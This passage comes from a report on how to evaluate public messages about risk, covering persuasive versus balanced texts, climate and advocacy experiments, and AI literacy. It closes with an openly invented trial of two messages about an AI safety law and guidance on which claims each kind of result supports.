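| Nuclear power: trust in the information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: trust in the people who produced it | 4.35 | 4.63 |

Readers of the two vaccine texts did not differ reliably in trust or in willingness to get vaccinated. With nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text and its producers more, but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. A government office choosing between the two nuclear texts would therefore have picked a different one depending on whether it measured only trust or only support.

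People's earlier opinions help to explain why the balanced text gained trust in one experiment and not in the other. In both, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, while people already in favour trusted the two about equally. Most of the vaccine sample was in favour, so the sceptics had little effect on the average. The 14% who were most enthusiastic about vaccines even trusted the persuasive text slightly more. A campaign group that tests its AI leaflet only on its own supporters could therefore conclude that admitting a treaty's drawbacks doesn't increase trust, because it would have left out the readers most likely to appreciate the admission.

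The experiments can't show whether the persuasive nuclear text raised support or the balanced one lowered it, because there was no control group that read neither. If the balanced text did lower support, that would not make it a failure, since some readers may have had good reason to change their minds when they learned about the cost. Support was also a secondary outcome. People only rated their own comprehension, so the experiments don't show which text taught them more. Both persuasive texts argued for a technology, and a warning against one might work differently. Kerr and colleagues suggest testing a text that gives all the balanced information and then openly recommends a choice, which is the kind of text a campaign group would need if it wanted to be candid about AI.

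### Belief, support and action

The best message can also depend on whether a campaign wants people to believe something, support a policy or do some work. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person tried one of them or, as a control, read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The researchers then measured four outcomes. The last was a tedious task in which people could search sets of numbers for a pattern, and the researchers paid for one tree for every page completed, up to eight.

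| Outcome | Most effective approach | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information on social media | A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

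The gloomy message was the best at getting people to share information, but it reduced tree planting, and it lowered policy support among people who had doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced. A campaign that measured only sharing would have rated this message the most effective and missed its other effects.

Tree planting may have fallen partly because the approaches that reduced it also took the longest, leaving people with less patience for the number task. When the team adjusted for time, some approaches still reduced planting, but five others increased it. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, which partly explains the small effects on belief and support.

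In all 12 groups, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees. But writing the letter raised support and reduced planting. So even when two outcomes are correlated across people, a message that raises one may not raise the other. Supporters of an AI treaty probably write to their representatives more often than its opponents, but a leaflet that persuades more people to support the treaty may not lead any of them to write.

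Experience is a poor guide to which messages will make people act. In a linked study that Vlasceanu and colleagues describe, academics predicted effects on belief and support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted effects on tree planting. Another comparison of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their personal carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations widely promote the method.

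### Advocacy and a scientist's credibility

A message can also change what people think of the person who delivers it, which matters to an AI researcher deciding whether to call publicly for a treaty. In 2017, *Controversy matters* noted that scientists on both sides of the debate about advocacy relied more on assumptions and anecdotes than on evidence. Researchers have since run more experiments, and their results seem to conflict.

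In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others the scientist took part, and in the rest only ordinary citizens were involved. Readers found the scientist no less credible for taking part than for endorsing the protest, but neither kind of involvement changed their views on oil and gas drilling.

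*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) did find that activism can make scientists seem less credible. In its second study, 636 Americans read about two environmental scientists. One taught classes and organised lectures, while the other organised street protests and had been arrested for trying to block a train. Participants rated the credibility of the first scientist's findings at 8.15 out of 10 and the second's at 6.71. They also trusted the activist's whole field slightly less (5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52).

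Both findings can be right because the studies used different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who protested with one who endorsed the protest, so both had taken sides. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist scientist with one who had not taken sides. Their participants also rated both scientists one after the other, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

How much advocacy hurts a scientist's credibility depends on what the scientist does. In Thürmer and colleagues' first study, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence, compared with 5.65 for one who gave interviews as a neutral expert. People agreed with the two about equally. The interview study *Advocacy* cites evidence that climate scientists can call for widely accepted measures without losing credibility, though certain policies are exceptions. An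 AI researcher who signs a statement or gives evidence to a legislature is much closer to these milder forms of advocacy than to a scientist who blocks a train.

Credibility also depends on the audience. People who considered themselves activists rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 8.10, while everyone else rated it at 5.98. Campaigners who judge a protest by their friends' reactions will therefore underestimate how much credibility they lose with other people.

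Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists can also lose credibility by acknowledging their values, though this depends partly on whether the audience shares those values. The possible loss is worth measuring, but it is a poor reason to hide an interest that readers would want to know about. None of these experiments was about AI, so a group that plans to put a well-known researcher's name on its leaflet should test the leaflet with and without the name.

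### Knowledge of AI and worry about it

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support a general rule that knowing more about AI makes people either more or less concerned, partly because researchers mean different things by "knowing about AI". Campaigners tend to assume that people will worry more once they understand AI, and companies tend to assume the opposite. Without measuring both knowledge and concern, a communicator cannot reliably infer a change in one from a change in the other.

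Awareness of AI can mean having heard a lot about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 26% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI in 2022, 33% in 2023 and 48% in 2026. That share rose by 15 points after 2023, but Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share who felt more concerned than excited barely changed over that period.

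Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), who wrote the first of these reports, also compared people by how much they had heard:

| Expected effect of AI over the next 20 years | Heard a lot | Heard a little |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for society | 20% | 13% |
| Negative for society | 39% | 41% |
| Not sure about society | 8% | 16% |
| Positive for them personally | 29% | 17% |
| Negative for them personally | 31% | 31% |

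People who had heard a lot were more hopeful and less often unsure, but about as likely as others to expect harm. Hope and worry may be separate feelings. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a 2026 study of trainee teachers, draws on earlier research that measured them separately because someone can both find AI useful and fear its consequences.

In a survey of 1,482 nursing students, *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found that students with higher AI literacy were less anxious about AI (a correlation of −0.43). But nursing students may be anxious about unfamiliar software or their jobs, so this result is weak evidence about fear of a catastrophe. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to it, because they were more likely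 to see it as magical. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link. Teaching people how AI works might therefore make them less keen to use it without making them more afraid of it.

AI specialists who know more about the arguments for AI safety seem to worry more. Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those who were less familiar with it. Learning about the arguments may have worried these experts, or those who were already worried may have sought the arguments out.

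These results are all correlations, and they point in different directions. Readers may become more worried or stay calm after reading the AI leaflet, but neither reaction is evidence of how well they understood it.

### An invented trial of two messages

Two different messages can both count as successful on the same set of trial results. Suppose 3,000 adults first say what matters more to them, preventing AI disasters or getting AI's benefits sooner. Half choose safety and half choose benefits. The researchers then randomly assign them, in groups of 1,000, to read message A, message B or a leaflet on home insulation. Message A is a short, vivid appeal to support an AI safety law. Message B explains what the same law would do, what it would cost and why experts disagree about it.

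As in the measure for prenatal screening, a choice counts as informed if the person passes a knowledge test and chooses in line with their values. Here that means supporting the law if they put safety first and opposing it if they put benefits first.

| | Control group | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the knowledge test | 40% | 42% | 65% |
| Supported the law | 50% | 62% | 53% |
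| Support among people who put safety first | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Support among people who put benefits first | 40% | 52% | 34% |
| Made an informed choice | 26% | 27% | 50% |

Message A succeeds as advocacy. Its sponsor wanted more support for the law, and the message raised support by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 4. But it taught people almost nothing, and the share who made an informed choice hardly changed. It persuaded people who put benefits first as readily as people who put safety first, so some of its new supporters may stop supporting the law when they hear that it could delay new medicines.

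Message B succeeded in informing people, since many more passed the test and the share who made an informed choice almost doubled. But a campaigner would be disappointed, because support rose by only 3 points and the margin of error is again about 4. She might report, based on that figure alone, that the message had no effect on opinion.

She would be wrong, because the average combines two changes in opposite directions. Support rose by 12 points in one half of the sample, which adds 6 points to the average, and fell by 6 points in the other half, which subtracts 3. At least 9 in 100 readers must have made a different choice because of message B, three times the average change of 3 points.

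Those 9 are a minority of the people message B helped. The share of people whose choice fitted their values, whether or not they passed the test, was 60% in the control group and 69% with message B. The share who made an informed choice was 24 points higher with message B. Most of that gain therefore came from people who learned more but whose choices would have fitted their values anyway. A survey that asked only about support would have missed these people.

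Message B also widened the gap in support between the two halves from 20 points to 38. This could look like polarisation, and a message that merely annoyed people who put benefits first might also widen the gap. The researchers can check for this by comparing the two halves' test scores. If scores rose in both halves, people probably applied the same facts to different values. If scores rose only among people who put safety first, the others may have rejected the message without taking it in.

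The researchers need to ask about values before anyone reads a message, since a frightening text could change the answers, and they should plan the comparison in advance. The sorting is also crude, because someone who puts safety first might oppose the law because she thinks it is too weak, and the researchers would wrongly count her choice as conflicting with her values.

### What each result allows a communicator to claim

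Organisations often report what their messages achieved in vague phrases such as "raised awareness". The evidence is often a count of clicks or views, and views can include people who scrolled past the message. Warren and Duckett point out that such counts don't show whether a message changed people's knowledge, behaviour, policy support or trust.

"Updated beliefs" suggests that people weighed the evidence and changed their minds accordingly. Kestin and Soares draw this conclusion about the Harvard event, partly because people whose estimates of the risk rose also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker could raise both estimates and confidence without good evidence. To show that people are responding to evidence, a researcher could give strong evidence to one randomly chosen group and weak evidence to another. If both groups change their views by the same amount, the quality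 of the evidence probably had little effect.

| Result | Strongest claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| A post about the law gets a million views | "Our post got a million views" | "We raised awareness of the law" |
| A month later, more of the message group than of the control group have heard of the law | "The message raised awareness of the law among participants" | "We informed people about the law" |
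| Estimates of the risk are higher after a talk than before it | "People who answered both times gave higher estimates after the talk" | "The audience updated its beliefs in line with the evidence" |
| 65% of message B's readers pass the test, compared with 40% of the control group | "The message taught participants facts about the law" | "We informed the public" |
| 50% of message B's readers make an informed choice, compared with 26% | "The message helped participants choose in line with the facts and their values" | "Informed people support the law" |
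| 62% of message A's readers support the law, compared with 50% | "The message raised support among participants by about 12 points" | "The public supports the law" |
| 70% of a representative sample favour the law in a poll | "Most adults favoured the law as the poll described it" | "The public supports the law whatever it costs" |

"We informed the public" is the hardest of these claims to support. It requires a test of understanding, as well as evidence that the message reached a large and varied share of the population and that those people learned from it under ordinary conditions. Participants in a trial read a leaflet because someone has asked or paid them to, while people at home may throw it away unread. A communicator who has only tested the leaflet in a trial can say that it informs people who read it.

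A claim that "the public supports" something is easier to justify but also easy to overstate. People in message A's group had just read an appeal that most of the country had never seen, so their 62% is an estimate of what support might be if everyone read it. The control group's 50% is a better guide to current opinion, if the sample is representative.

### Naming the aim and the main outcome in advance

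Communicators are most tempted to use these phrases when a message has failed at its original purpose. A campaign group that tested message B and found only a 3-point rise in support could claim that its goal had been to educate people. An agency that tested message A and found no gain in knowledge could present the rise in support as a success. Both would be quoting accurate figures, but readers would not know that the goal had changed.

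A message can also appear to succeed by chance. If a message has no effect and its sponsor measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To prevent both problems, the sponsor can publish its aim and one main outcome before collecting data, then report every outcome it measured.

The main outcome for an advocate is support for a named policy, or an action such as writing to a representative. She should also measure:

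- False beliefs. If message A's new supporters think that the law would ban chatbots, she has won them by mistake and should correct the text.
- Trust among people who disagreed with her at the start, because she may need them to listen again. Kerr and colleagues found that these were the people most likely to trust a persuasive text less than a balanced one.
- Support after people have read the best case against the policy.

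For a communicator who aims to inform, the main outcome is the share of people who make an informed choice, or how much people know if they have no choice to make. She should also measure trust among sceptics and whether people's confidence matches what they know.

She should also measure support, even though she has no preferred answer. If support rises equally among people with opposite values while their knowledge hardly changes, as happened with message A, the text is probably pushing readers in one direction. She can then look for a loaded phrase or a drawback the text leaves out.

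A campaign group could report on message A like this: "We wanted to increase support for the law. In a randomised trial of 3,000 adults, 62% of those who read our message supported it, compared with 50% of the control group. Readers did not understand the law noticeably better than the control group did." An agency could report on message B like this: "We wanted to help people decide about the law. Half of our readers made an informed choice, compared with 26% of the control group. Support rose among people who put safety first and fell among people who put AI's benefits first."

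Few organisations publish anything like this. Warren and Duckett find that evaluation of risk communication is still relatively rare, despite decades of recommendations. They suggest this may be because of staff turnover, a lack of money, and the reluctance of people who run campaigns to uncover their own failures. An organisation can make evaluation easier for its staff by hiring outsiders to run the test and agreeing beforehand to publish the results, whatever they are.
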